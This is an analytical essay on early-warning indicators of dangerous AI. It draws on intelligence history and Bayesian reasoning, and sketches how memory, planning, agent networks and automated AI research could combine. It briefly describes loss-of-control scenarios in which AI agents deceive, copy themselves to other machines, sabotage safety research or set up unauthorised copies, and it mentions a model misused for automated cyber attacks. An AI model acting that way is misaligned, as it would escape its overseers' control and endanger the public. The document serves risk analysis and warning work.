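# Leading indicators that separate lines of AI research are combining into dangerous systems

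## What a leading indicator of dangerous AI would have to show

Most research in artificial intelligence improves one aspect of a system at a time, such as its memory or the cost of training it. Taken alone, most of this work is harmless, and a good deal of it is useful. But a system that combines enough abilities, at a high enough level, could help someone carry out a mass attack, or its operators could lose control of it. A leading indicator is a sign of such a danger that appears early enough for someone to act before the danger arrives.

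Suppose three papers come out in the same year. A university group publishes a memory method that lets an AI model keep track of its own work for weeks. A company publishes a planning method that lets a model break a large goal into steps and revise them as needed. Another team publishes a training recipe that cuts the cost of a capable model by 90%. A hospital could use the memory method to follow a patient's treatment, a shipping firm could use the planning method to plan its routes, and a poor university could use the recipe to train its own model. Someone who read only one of these papers would have no reason to raise an alarm. But a system built from all three could carry out a long and complicated project, such as breaking into a power company's network, without a person directing each step, and a small group could afford to build it. A leading indicator would have to show that someone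 can now combine the three methods and that the result would be dangerous.

All three papers are *component research*, meaning work that improves one part or ability of an AI system without building the whole. An *integrated system* is one in which several such abilities work together on a task without a person connecting them. If an engineer has to copy the planner's output into another program every morning, the system is not integrated, however good its parts are. *Convergence* means that separate lines of research have produced results that can be joined into one integrated system. This may happen some time before anyone joins them, and a warning during that interval would still be useful.

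*Dangerous AI* is an integrated system able to cause catastrophe, through misuse or by escaping human control. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that polled 272 experts, uses a slightly wider category, which covers capabilities that may cause mass harm through malicious people, AI systems with the wrong goals, or system failure. The narrower definition excludes an ordinary breakdown unless the operators can no longer stop what the system is doing.

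Most integrated systems are not dangerous. One example is a customer-service agent that remembers a caller, plans a refund and operates the payment software. An analyst therefore needs some evidence of what a combined system could do, as well as evidence that lines of research are converging.

### Listing an enemy's preparations in advance

Intelligence services took up a related problem after the Second World War. Cancelled leave, a troop train and a new travel restriction each have innocent explanations, and an analyst has to judge whether together they amount to preparation for an attack. The practice that developed in response is called indications intelligence, or indications and warning.

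*The Origins of Indications Intelligence*, Sayle's chapter in the history *The Next War* (2025), traces how the practice began. After the communist coup in Prague in February 1948, British analysts gave their American counterparts a checklist for judging Soviet intentions in East Germany. The Americans expanded it to 112 indicators, and the Joint Intelligence Committee in London cut those to 81. By November 1950, American officers were staffing a watch room at the CIA day and night. In 1954 the US government created a National Indications Center, which served a committee drawn from the main intelligence agencies.

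Thomas Patton, who worked in this system, described its method in *The Monitoring of War Indicators* in 1959. An indicator is a major action that the Soviets "must take" before they are ready for war. An indication is evidence that they are taking that action or have taken it. For instance, large-scale civil defence preparation was an indicator. If an embassy employee in Moscow noticed that the fire engines had gone from their usual stations, that might have been an indication of it. In the invented AI case, analysts might list as an indicator "one system completes a month-long project with no person passing work between its parts". A test record of a system doing so would be an indication.

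*Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) keeps the same distinction, but its indicators are known or theoretical steps that an adversary "should or may take", a lower bar than Patton's "must". Cynthia Grabo, who specialised in warning for the US government from 1949 to 1980, wrote the book in the early 1970s as a classified textbook. The absence of a step is reassuring if the step is unavoidable and analysts would see it if it happened, but means little if the step is optional. For AI, the candidates for "must" are *precursors*, advances that a dangerous system needs or that usually come shortly before one. People often dispute whether a particular advance is needed, since engineers may find a way around it.

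One reason to agree on the list beforehand, while things are calm, is that it makes evidence a little harder to explain away once it arrives. Grabo had watched analysts accept a military buildup as a sign of attack in wartime, then offer implausible explanations for the same kind of buildup in peacetime.

Grabo's analysts compiled their lists of indicators from logic and long precedent, the enemy's military doctrine, and its behaviour in recent crises. She valued the crises most, especially those that ended in military action, because analysts could then be sure that the preparations had been in earnest. After the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, for example, they used what they had learned to refine the lists. Analysts of AI have logic and know something of how laboratories work, but they have no catastrophe caused by an integrated AI system to study, so they lack the evidence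 that Grabo thought theory could not replace.

A list of indicators is also less useful than it looks. CIA's *Watchman for All Seasons* concedes that real evidence is much murkier than the ideal, in which an analyst adds up all the positive and negative indicators to determine how ready the enemy is. According to Grabo, even a major mobilisation may involve only a small fraction of the actions on a full list, and collectors will observe an even smaller fraction. She wrote that ticking off items had never produced warning and never would. She preferred a chronology that listed every odd event under the date it happened, not the date someone reported it, so that analysts might notice connections between distant events.

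Her account of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis is the closest parallel to the problem of separate research lines. Some analysts had found Soviet behaviour strange since early that year. But one group studied the Soviet Union and Berlin, another studied Latin America, and they worked largely apart almost until the missiles were found in Cuba. Few people asked whether Moscow's expectations about Berlin had anything to do with the Caribbean. An expert on AI memory who reads only memory papers could miss a connection to other research in much the same way.

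### Leading, coincident and lagging

The word "leading" comes from the study of business cycles. According to *Lagging, Leading, And Coincident Indicators*, leading indicators generally turn before the economy does, coincident indicators turn at about the same time, and lagging indicators turn afterwards. The Conference Board's *How Are Business Cycles Measured?* explains that the leading index is supposed to forecast the coincident index. Calling a sign "leading" therefore requires specifying what it leads. Economists can also use many past recessions to check whether a series turned early.

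Even people who plan for war can struggle to agree on what a leading indicator should show. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* recounts a meeting at which American officers tried to define an unmistakable indicator of an approaching conflict. After more than ninety minutes they were still rejecting one another's definitions.

If the event to be predicted is a dangerous AI system coming into existence, then a test in which the finished system shows its dangerous ability is a coincident indicator, and the harm the system goes on to do is a lagging one. Risk thresholds are a common proposal, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes them as "early warnings or red lines", often defined by measurable indicators such as tests of models. A threshold set at the level where catastrophe becomes possible can work as a red line, but it can't give early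 warning, because a model that crosses it can already cause a catastrophe. An early warning needs a lower threshold and some reason to believe that the path from the lower level to the higher one takes a while.

Signs are hard to sort by how early they come. Patton's office grouped indicators into four stages, from long-range preparations to actions that immediately precede an attack, but by Grabo's time most lists had dropped the stages because the timing kept misleading people. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in late August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border in early May, so a supposedly last-minute step came more than three months before the invasion. Before suppressing the Hungarian revolt in 1956, the Soviets compressed all their preparations into a few days. Research advances should be at least as hard to assign to stages. In the invented case, the cheap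 training recipe is an early sign if nobody has yet solved memory and planning, but it is the last missing piece if both methods already exist.

*Lead time* is the time between a warning and the event it warns of, and it can shrink without anyone making a mistake. Sayle recounts in *The Origins of Indications Intelligence* that in 1954 American intelligence estimated it could give thirty days to six months' warning of a full-scale Soviet attack if the Soviets mobilised first. The same estimate gave the warning time for 1957 as perhaps a few hours, and in some cases no more than radar would provide. Patton admitted that indicator lists often became obsolete quickly and that his colleagues had found nothing satisfactory for missiles.

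Persuading people also takes up some of the lead time. In mid-November 1950, an American intelligence committee judged that major Chinese intervention in Korea was likely, about ten days before the Chinese offensive. Nobody ordered the advancing American and allied troops to halt. Grabo counts this as a failure of warning, even though the judgment was right, because it led to no action.

### Warning, horizon scanning and forecasting

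People tend to confuse warning, horizon scanning and forecasting. *Warning* means checking whether a danger that someone has already described is approaching. *Horizon scanning* is a systematic search for early signs of developments not yet widely noticed. *Forecasting* means estimating when something will happen, or how probable it is by a given date.

A scanner might be the first to notice that an obscure memory method matters. This work requires different habits from extending a known trend. A writer in War on the Rocks complained that intelligence agencies often use the word "emerging" for established trends that are merely continuing. Truly emergent behaviour, on this account, is new and arises "unpredictably but not unforeseeably" from small interactions in a complex system. Convergence could fit that description. An analyst who extends the trends in memory and planning separately may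 never see what the two do together.

Grabo drew the line between warning and forecasting from experience. In the first week of October 1969, American analysts began predicting a major North Vietnamese offensive in northern Laos. They repeated the prediction for eight weeks, then dropped it because no offensive had come and readers had begun to doubt them. The offensive came in mid-February. To those readers, the warning must have looked like a *false alarm*, a warning of a danger that was not there. If the analysts had never issued it, the result would have been a *miss*, a real danger that nobody warned about. Grabo concluded that analysts have a good chance of judging whether an enemy is preparing to attack, a smaller chance of judging whether the preparations are complete, and the smallest chance of predicting the day of the attack.

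Forecasts suggest that the arrival of advanced AI is also hard to date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, reviews the forecasting methods. Prediction markets and models based on computing power put human-level AI in the 2030s. The latest large expert survey gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, thirteen years earlier than the previous survey, and rewording a question can shift answers by ten to fifteen years. The review therefore recommends tying plans to observable triggers instead of dates. Analysts can recognise a trigger without agreeing on when it will happen. The review's examples include AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and *AI research automation*, the share of AI research and engineering done by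 AI systems instead of people, rising above 50 percent.

### Parts with harmless uses, and builders who mean no harm

So far the war analysts' method carries over fairly well. Two features of AI strain it.

The parts are *dual-use*, meaning they have both harmless and harmful applications. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says this is common in scientific knowledge, and warns that broadly suppressing such capabilities could hold back medicine and defensive research. It proposes controls on dangerous capabilities, users and actions rather than on whole fields of science. Indicators probably need to be similarly narrow, because progress in a whole field, such as planning, will continue whether or not anything dangerous is on the way.

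War preparations are ambiguous too, and an early experiment showed how to measure the trouble. Ramsey and Boerner, in *A Study in Indications Methodology*, started from the National Indications Center's list of 123 indicators and took a sample of 28. They asked five people experienced in warning to score each indicator against seven explanations, among them surprise attack, limited war, guerrilla war and a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. A score of +2 meant that the indicator strongly supported the explanation, and −2 that it counted strongly against it. When the researchers plotted average scores for eight of the indicators, surprise attack had a profile of its own, while limited war and guerrilla war looked nearly alike. An indicator with the same score under two explanations gives no help in choosing between them, however high the score is. (The scores were opinions, so the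 exercise measured how far the judges agreed and not whether they were right.)

The same exercise can be applied to the memory paper, which has two possible explanations. Either someone will soon be able to build a dangerous system, or AI companies are improving their products as usual. The paper fits both about equally well, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it should hardly change anyone's mind about which is true.

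Grabo argued that an extraordinary military buildup is often the best single evidence of a state's intent, and that a state that calls up half a million reservists is rarely bluffing, because there are cheaper ways to bluff. This reasoning fails for AI companies, which build expensive capabilities in order to sell them. Sarma and colleagues treat heavy investment as a real signal, since investors are making informed bets with their own money. But investment indicates where capabilities are going, not whether anyone wants to do harm.

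Patton wanted his analysts to assume, as a working hypothesis, that the Soviets were looking for an opportune time to attack. A company that builds a dangerous AI system may have no hostile intent. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), which applies indications and warning to AI, defines loss of control in terms of unintended outcomes and doesn't require a hostile aim. Misuse does involve a hostile person, but that person is often not the builder. The AI company Anthropic reported that attackers had misused its model for a largely automated set of cyber attacks in 2025, a case that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites. An analyst looking for hostile intent within Anthropic would have missed those attackers.

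Without an enemy, analysts have no secret decision to uncover and no attack date to guess. They still have to detect capability, which Grabo thought they should establish first in any case. In the invented case, another good paper on memory would add little evidence. A test in which one system used all three methods to break into a realistic network over several weeks, at a price a small group could afford, would be strong evidence. But it would be a coincident indicator, because the dangerous system would already exist. A leading indicator would have to be a lesser feat, perhaps passing the same test with only two of the methods combined, or completing intrusions that take days instead of weeks. Analysts would also need grounds for thinking that the remaining step is likely to follow, but not so quickly that the warning is useless.

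## How much a warning sign should change an analyst's mind

Suppose a new system passes the lesser test by breaking into a realistic network in a few days, using two of the three methods. How worried an analyst should be depends on two numbers. The *base rate* is how common the danger is among all cases of this kind, before considering the evidence in this one. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not.

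Suppose that 20 of 1,000 AI projects, or 2%, are on course to produce a dangerous system. An indicator that appears in 80% of dangerous projects and 20% of harmless ones has a likelihood ratio of 4. It will appear in 16 of the 20 dangerous projects and 196 of the 980 harmless ones. Only about 7.5% of the 212 projects that show it are therefore dangerous, far fewer than someone who noticed only the 80% would guess.

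The sum is quicker in odds, using a rule that bears the name of the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds here are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Multiplying by 4 gives 4 to 49, which is 4 chances in 53, or 7.5% again. A second indicator multiplies the odds again if it is independent of the first, meaning that its chance of appearing depends on whether the danger is real but not on whether the first indicator has appeared. Three independent indicators, each with a ratio of 4, multiply the odds by 64. The odds are then 64 to 49, a probability of about 57%.

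A low base rate also makes it easy to look like a good forecaster. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950 and denied every year that war was coming. He reputedly said that he had been wrong only twice.

### Three signs, or one sign three times

Suppose a company trains a model with ten times the usual computing power, and in one week it sets records on tests of memory, planning and coding. If the extra computing power explains all three records, they count as one piece of evidence, and the probability stays at 7.5% instead of rising to 57%. If the second and third records each carry a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 once the first is known, the three together raise the odds ninefold, and the probability is about 16%.

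The CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick had to decide how to count repeated reports of the same event when he tested Bayes' rule on old intelligence in 1967. *A Theorem for Prediction* describes his solution, which was to count events, not reports. Successive photographs of one missile site counted once, and so did a run of broadcasts on one propaganda theme. Further reports could make him surer that an event had happened, but they couldn't make the event stronger evidence. By the same rule, a dozen papers and news stories about one AI model count as a single piece of evidence.

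Component research has a different weakness. Its likelihood ratios are close to 1, as with the memory paper discussed earlier. In *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, Schweitzer gives an example from 1976, when Israel's finance minister described the country's economic situation as one of war and scarcity. Schweitzer supposes an analyst who thinks there is a 99% chance of such a remark if Israel is planning to attack Syria, and an 80% chance if it isn't. The remark then raises the probability of an attack from 10% to 12%. The memory paper is weaker evidence still. If it has a 95% chance of appearing in the dangerous case and a 90% chance in the harmless one, it raises the probability of the dangerous case from 2% to 2.1%.

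Two abilities found together can be evidence of danger even when neither is evidence alone. Suppose that half of all dangerous projects have long memory and half have long-range planning, and that the same is true of harmless projects. Each ability then has a likelihood ratio of 1. But harmless products tend to specialise. A hospital's system needs memory and a shipping firm's needs planning, and only 9% of harmless projects have both. Among dangerous projects the two usually occur together, and 45% have both, while the rest are dangerous in other ways. Finding both in one system therefore has a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises a 2% probability of danger to about 9%. An analyst who assessed the abilities separately and multiplied the two ratios would get 1 and leave the estimate at 2%.

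These figures are invented, and ordinary commercial development could change them. If every office assistant comes to have both memory and planning, the 9% will climb towards 45% and the combination will become weak evidence. Zlotnick's 1972 paper *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes a similar loss in the run-up to a war. A large country threatens a small neighbour for weeks and then moves troops to the border. The threats have already ruled out a relaxed peace, so the analyst is choosing between invasion and a determined bluff. Troop movements are about equally likely in either case, so their likelihood ratio is about 1, although they look decisive in hindsight.

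Schweitzer also warns that the method needs the explanations to be mutually exclusive, and he names "a purely peaceful nuclear capability" as a case where they overlap. Dual-use AI poses the same problem, because a single system can be both a good product and capable of causing a catastrophe. It is probably safer to compare "this system could cause a catastrophe" with "it could not", and to leave out the builder's purpose.

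### How probable is probable enough

Even a correct probability doesn't settle whether to act. Let *C* be the cost of a false alarm, *L* the loss from a miss, and *p* the probability that the danger is real. If officials act, they risk paying for a false alarm, at an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. If they wait, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. Acting is the better choice when *p* × *L* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to:

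*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If *C* is 1 and *L* is 20, the threshold is 1/21, or just under 5%. A single indicator that raises the probability to 7.5% is therefore enough to justify an alarm, even though more than nine in ten alarms will be false. Across the 1,000 projects, the 196 false alarms cause 196 units of loss, while catching 16 dangerous projects prevents 320.

This threshold assumes that responding to a real danger always works and costs nothing extra. If the response prevents only half the loss, the threshold rises to 1/11, or about 9%, and the same indicator no longer justifies acting.

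The more serious problem is that nobody agrees on *C*, *L* or the base rate, and no AI catastrophe has occurred to estimate them from. The table keeps the indicator's ratio at 4 and changes only the base rate. Its last column gives the ratio that all the evidence combined would need to justify acting when a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Base rate | After one indicator | After three independent indicators | Ratio needed to act |
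|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.8% | 11% | 25 |
| 2% | 7.5% | 57% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 31% | 88% | None: 10% is already past the threshold |

Two analysts can agree completely about an indicator and still disagree about whether to act on it, for example because they disagree about *L*, how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. With a base rate of 2%, anyone who puts *L* above 49 should act before seeing any indicator. Many people who worry about human extinction would put it far higher, so under the formula they should always act, and indicators are of no use to them.

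People with quite different base rates may still agree on cheap measures, because *C* depends on what officials propose to do. An extra round of testing is cheap, so a small probability can justify it. Halting a company's research might cost half as much as the loss it is meant to prevent, in which case the threshold is 33%. An indicator that brings the probability to 7.5% could justify the testing but not the halt.

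### Whether the warning comes in time

A correct warning can also come too late. Suppose that a system becomes dangerous when it can complete a month-long project (about 160 working hours), and that the length of project AI systems can manage keeps doubling. An indicator set at 20 hours would trigger three doublings before that point. That gives 21 months' warning if each doubling takes seven months, but only 12 if each takes four.

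If companies and governments need 18 months to confirm the warning and respond, they would have three months to spare at the slower rate but would be six months short at the faster one. The pace could also change along the way. One doubling in seven months followed by two in four months each would take 15 months, leaving them three months short.

One remedy is to set the indicator lower. To give 18 months' warning at the faster rate, it must be four and a half doublings below the danger level, at about seven hours. But many more harmless systems can complete a seven-hour project, so the likelihood ratio falls and false alarms increase. The other remedy is to prepare the response in advance, so that it takes less than a year.

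An analyst who waits for the second and third indicators may reach 57% with too few months left to act on it. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes a foreword in which Schelling, an economist, listed causes of surprise. One is that people fail to act decisively until they are certain that the moment has come, and by then it is "usually too late".

### The CIA tries Bayes' rule

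American intelligence officers tried this reasoning on real problems from 1967 onwards, hoping to correct people's tendency to underestimate the combined weight of evidence. Zlotnick reported that in experiments at the University of Michigan, people gave ratios for how strongly each event in an invented crisis pointed to war. When those ratios together implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, the same people typically offered odds of about 2 to 1. The CIA's idea was to have analysts supply the ratios and a machine multiply them.

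The first test went back over the months before the Cuban missile crisis. Zlotnick set the starting odds, as of January 1962, at 10 to 1 against the Soviet Union shipping strategic missiles to Cuba. Analysts then gave each later event a likelihood ratio and a rating for reliability. In one report a Cuban, by one account Che Guevara, called NATO's bases a belt around the Soviet Union and said Cuba would be the belt's buckle by September. Analysts gave this report a ratio of 1.5 to 1 and a reliability of 0.5. The odds against missiles had fallen to 3 to 1 by mid-September and were even by the end of the first week of October.

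This is a respectable result, but the analysts made their judgments in 1967, when everyone knew about the missiles. The result also depended heavily on their starting odds. The evidence shifted the odds about tenfold in all, so if the analysts had begun at 100 to 1 against, they would have reached October at 10 to 1 against and probably alarmed nobody. Zlotnick recognized that, with few separate events to count, the starting odds could dominate the answer. He suggested that an analyst might do best to report how far the evidence had moved the odds. That seems like good advice for AI too, since readers could then apply their own base rates.

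Bayes' rule had a live test in 1969, when some intelligence officers thought the Soviet Union might attack China within a month. Fisk reports in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* that on 30 August, six senior analysts from six CIA offices put the chance of an attack at anywhere from 20% to 85%. Each week in September, the analysts gave a new intuitive estimate and separately listed the events that had influenced them. These lists were merged into one, with overlapping items combined. Each analyst then judged how probable every event would have been if war was coming and if it wasn't, and Bayes' rule turned those judgments into a second estimate.

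No attack came, so lower estimates were closer to the truth. For five of the six analysts, the Bayesian estimate had always been lower than the intuitive one. The exception was Analyst B, who had started at 85% and whose Bayesian estimates were higher than his intuitive ones. The result is only weak evidence for the method, because any procedure that lowered estimates would have done well that month. Fisk didn't claim that the method forecast better. He valued it as an accounting system. It showed, for instance, that Analyst B thought the Soviet premier's visit to Peking was irrelevant, while Analyst E thought it a profound sign that there would be no war. Before the experiment, such disputes had gone unresolved because nobody had recorded what each analyst had considered.

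Later trials had similar results. From late 1973 to June 1974, analysts used the method to judge whether North Vietnam would launch a major offensive, and none came. Schweitzer wrote that these projects and a similar one on the Middle East had successfully predicted "non-events". In its critique of the North Vietnam project, the CIA (1974) concluded that nobody could tell whether the method would have given early warning. It found that most analysts needed only half an hour to two hours a week, and that their intuitive estimates tended to fall a week or two after the Bayesian figure did. The worst problem was that reports covered unusual events and ignored uneventful weeks, so when nothing happened the formula had no new evidence and the estimate stayed the same, even though the quiet might have been reassuring.

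The method was also awkward to use in a crisis, because the analysts it depended on would be busy writing urgent reports. The Middle East estimates were at least three days old by the time readers received them.

The wider effort to put numbers on intelligence judgments faded at about the same time. In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, began printing percentages in some of its reports. It surveyed 750 readers, and most of the 128 who replied liked them. Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, finds no definitive account of why the practice ended, but gives most weight to the departure of the officials who had pushed for it. Many other readers had never had much interest in the percentages. Some analysts feared that a percentage would make a hunch look precise. The agency also hadn't consistently checked which judgments came true, so the practice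 ended without a good test of whether it worked. Anyone who revives it for AI should record every estimate from the start, including those for months when little happens.

### Pearl Harbor and the case for pessimism

Bayes' rule helps only if somebody recognises the evidence and has thought of the right danger. Roberta Wohlstetter, in *Pearl Harbor*, her 1962 history of the Japanese attack, argued that the Americans had failed to do either. Several government agencies held some of the evidence in 1941. Bureaucracy delayed some of it, and secrecy kept some from the people who needed it. The rest was hard to pick out from what she called noise, the mass of incomplete and conflicting information that pointed elsewhere. According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, there were also signs of attacks on Siberia, the Panama Canal and the Philippines, and earlier false alarms had made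 the Americans less alert.

American planners had trouble believing that Japan would start a war it couldn't hope to win. The foreword to *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* calls this sort of failure "a poverty of expectations". The mathematical equivalent is giving a danger a probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise because zero times anything is zero. Schweitzer told his analysts to replace every zero with a very small number, but that works only for dangers already on the list. It can't account for a combination of AI abilities that nobody has imagined, which is one reason to continue horizon scanning alongside a list of indicators.

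Betts argued that intelligence failures are inevitable, even if better sorting and sharing of information reduce the noise, because evidence is ambiguous, people are ambivalent about it, and the reforms that follow each failure fade. In his view, the major failures came mostly from leaders who heard correct estimates and dismissed them. The usual remedies, such as appointing a devil's advocate or always assuming the worst, either take more time than leaders have or create new problems.

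Israel's experience in 1973 is his most useful case here. Its commanders thought an attack more likely in May, when none came, than in October, when Egypt and Syria attacked. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had wrongly expected an attack in May, and complained afterwards that he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers. In October, when he was right, he failed to persuade his colleagues. The threshold formula misses this effect because it counts the harm from each false alarm separately, when one false alarm can also make people less willing to believe the next. If nine alarms in ten are going to be false, as in the example above, officials need to hear that before the first one, and the early responses should take little money or effort.

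Betts also cites a paradox in judging warnings. If analysts predict an attack and the enemy calls it off because surprise is lost, the prediction looks wrong. If an AI company withheld a dangerous model after a warning, it would be similarly hard to tell whether the warning had been right.

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, object to judging intelligence by a handful of famous failures. American agencies had never systematically scored their estimates, so nobody knew how often they were right. Their objection is fair, but it doesn't refute Betts's main claim, because failures can be inevitable and still rare. Betts's later book recommended incremental changes over radical ones, according to FAS's *In Print* (2007).

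### How far to trust the analyst's own numbers

People supply the ratios and base rates in these calculations, and there is now good evidence on how well officials judge probabilities. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 national security officials at four military colleges and similar institutions. Most questions concerned checkable facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 58% of the time. Of the officials, 96% would have scored better if they had made every judgment with less certainty.

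The officials also leaned towards believing whatever they were asked about. Friedman asked some of them, for example, whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others whether ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to such a pair should add up to 100%, but they added up to 110%. An official who is asked only "Is a dangerous AI system close?" may therefore answer too high. Also asking how probable the evidence would be if companies were simply improving their products partly protects against this, and analysts need that probability to apply Bayes' rule anyway.

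These were quick survey answers, and considered analysis may be better. Friedman cites an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident. The Michigan subjects had also been too cautious. The findings may be compatible, since a person can be too sure of a first opinion and then too slow to change it, but none of these experiments tested for both in the same people.

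The results also have unclear implications for rare dangers. Statements that officials gave a 10% chance of being true were true 32% of the time. This might mean that officials underrate unlikely threats, but the statements were not about rare catastrophes, and raising every 2% estimate in proportion would produce many false alarms.

Friedman's most encouraging result concerns retraining people's thinking, which Betts had counted among the impractical or double-edged remedies. Before the survey, a randomly chosen group of officials spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average error score was 0.274, against 0.291 for those who hadn't read it. A perfect score is 0 and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25, so even the trained group did slightly worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Each official took the survey only once, so nobody knows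 how long the improvement lasted.

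## How separate AI advances could combine into a dangerous system

To choose indicators, analysts need some idea of how memory, planning and cheap training might end up in the same system. Researchers have described three ways. A company could train one model with all the abilities, programmers could connect existing models, or AI systems could take over so much AI research that the missing parts are developed early. All three are theoretical, and a real case might mix them.

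### One model that learns all the abilities

In the simplest account, a company trains a large model on text, computer code and practice tasks, and many abilities improve together. One network handles both planning and memory, so nobody has to connect separate systems. Convergence and integration therefore happen at the same time, which removes the interval between them when a warning would be most useful.

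A loss of control may require more than abilities. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) requires both that a system have abilities that could undermine human control, such as planning on its own and advanced programming, and that it use them that way, by design or by accident. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, cites a longer list of abilities, including a system's ability to deceive, understand its own situation, copy itself to other machines, and do AI research. For misuse, the abilities are enough because a person supplies the intention.

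The abilities a dangerous system needs are unlikely to reach a dangerous level at the same time. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) imagined a system that needs three traits, A, B and C. Work on A continues while researchers struggle with B and C, so by the time C reaches human level, A is probably far beyond it. For example, a model might plan brilliantly but fail at a month-long intrusion because it loses track of its work after two days. Once researchers solved the memory problem, the model would become an excellent intruder without passing through a mediocre stage that could have alerted people. Analysts who tested only the whole intrusion would see a series of failures and then a success. Separate tests of planning and memory would have shown them beforehand that only memory was missing.

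The developer sees the signs first, because it can test a model during training. Its lead time is whatever remains of the training run and the checks before release, probably weeks or months. Outsiders may have no lead time. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, note that OpenAI released GPT-4o on 14 May 2024 but published its safety document on 8 August, twelve weeks later. For its next major model, o1-preview, OpenAI published both on the same day. They also describe a rule in the European Union's AI Act that gives developers at most two weeks to notify the European Commission once they know that a model has, or will have, "high impact capabilities". Without such a notice, an outsider's best evidence is the previous model. If that model lacked only memory to become dangerous, and the company releases a model every six months, the outsider might have six months'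 warning.

### Joining models that already exist

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected advanced AI to be a growing collection of services, each performing some task, and argued that researchers were wrong to picture it as a single mind pursuing goals. Some services would develop new ones, and together they could do whatever a general intelligence could. In a 2018 EA Global talk of the same name, he described AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, as useful products of this technology rather than its centre. Drexler thought such a collection would be easier to control than one all-purpose agent, but warned that it could also empower bad actors and help people build dangerous agents.

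*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to today's agents. It suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it. In one example, a group of agents produces a financial analysis that none of them could do alone. One agent, the orchestrator, divides up the job. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse them. The orchestrator then assembles the results into a report.

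Tomašev and colleagues give two reasons why AGI might arrive this way. The first is that no single model had all the necessary skills when they wrote, though this reason weakens as models improve. The second, which looks more durable, is cost. A firm has little reason to pay for the strongest model when a cheap specialist can read its invoices. Specialists still have to find and instruct one another, so the researchers think that shared communication standards, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, may matter as much as the agents' own skills.

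Almost anyone could see the parts and the standards, perhaps years before the danger, but they are weak evidence because ordinary commerce needs them too. The final step could be very quick. Tomašev and colleagues say the change might come gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, when someone introduces a better orchestrator, the program that assigns tasks to the agents. Even if every agent in a network had passed its safety tests a year earlier, a new orchestrator could make the group dangerous in an afternoon. Only someone who had already tested the agents together, with the best orchestrator then available, would have much warning.

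It's also unclear who would notice such a system forming. A company can watch its own agents, but usually not the whole network. Tomašev and colleagues propose tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete, how often new partnerships produce new abilities, and whether lasting clusters of busy agents form. This would require records from many companies. Even then, there might be no clear moment when such a system arrives, so the researchers recommend watching trends as well as thresholds.

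Patchwork AGI is a higher standard than a warning analyst needs. It must handle a broad range of mental tasks, while breaking into a power company takes only some of them, so a group of agents could become dangerous long before it counted as AGI. A few people who privately combined three published methods on rented computers might also never appear in anyone's records of agent traffic.

Some of the parts may also be people. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a network that hires people for narrow jobs, as long as the network sets the objectives and coordinates the work. An analyst who dismissed every system that includes people would miss this case.

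### AI systems that do AI research

AI research is a set of tasks, and AI systems can take over some of them. Drexler called this the most direct path to an "intelligence explosion", in which better AI produces better AI at an accelerating pace. In his version, separate tools for writing code, designing experiments and checking results would be enough if each helped engineers build the next set of tools. No program would have to rewrite itself.

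Suppose a dangerous system still lacks three parts, and human researchers would need 8 months for each. Developing them one after another would take 24 months. If each finished part doubles the speed of research, the three take 8, 4 and 2 months, or 14 in all. An analyst who saw the first part finished after 8 months and assumed the same pace would expect the other two to take 16 more months, when they would take only 6. Real research may not double in speed each time, since some experiments take a fixed amount of time or computing power, but with any acceleration the system would arrive sooner than a forecast based on the past pace predicts.

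The research system could also be dangerous before it finishes anything. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) separates the risks of rapid progress from those of the automation itself. If AI agents do most of the work, people may oversee less of it and find accidents harder to spot. The agents could also sabotage safety research or set up unauthorised copies for dangerous purposes. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) treats automating research inside AI companies as a leading hypothesis for how people could lose control.

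Employees would see this first, in the share of research that AI systems do and in how quickly projects finish. Some months later, outsiders would see better models released more often, but they couldn't easily tell whether automation, extra chips or new staff had caused it. The earliest signs may come years before the danger, but because research would be speeding up, less time would be left than the past pace of progress suggests.

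### Necessary precursors and merely usual ones

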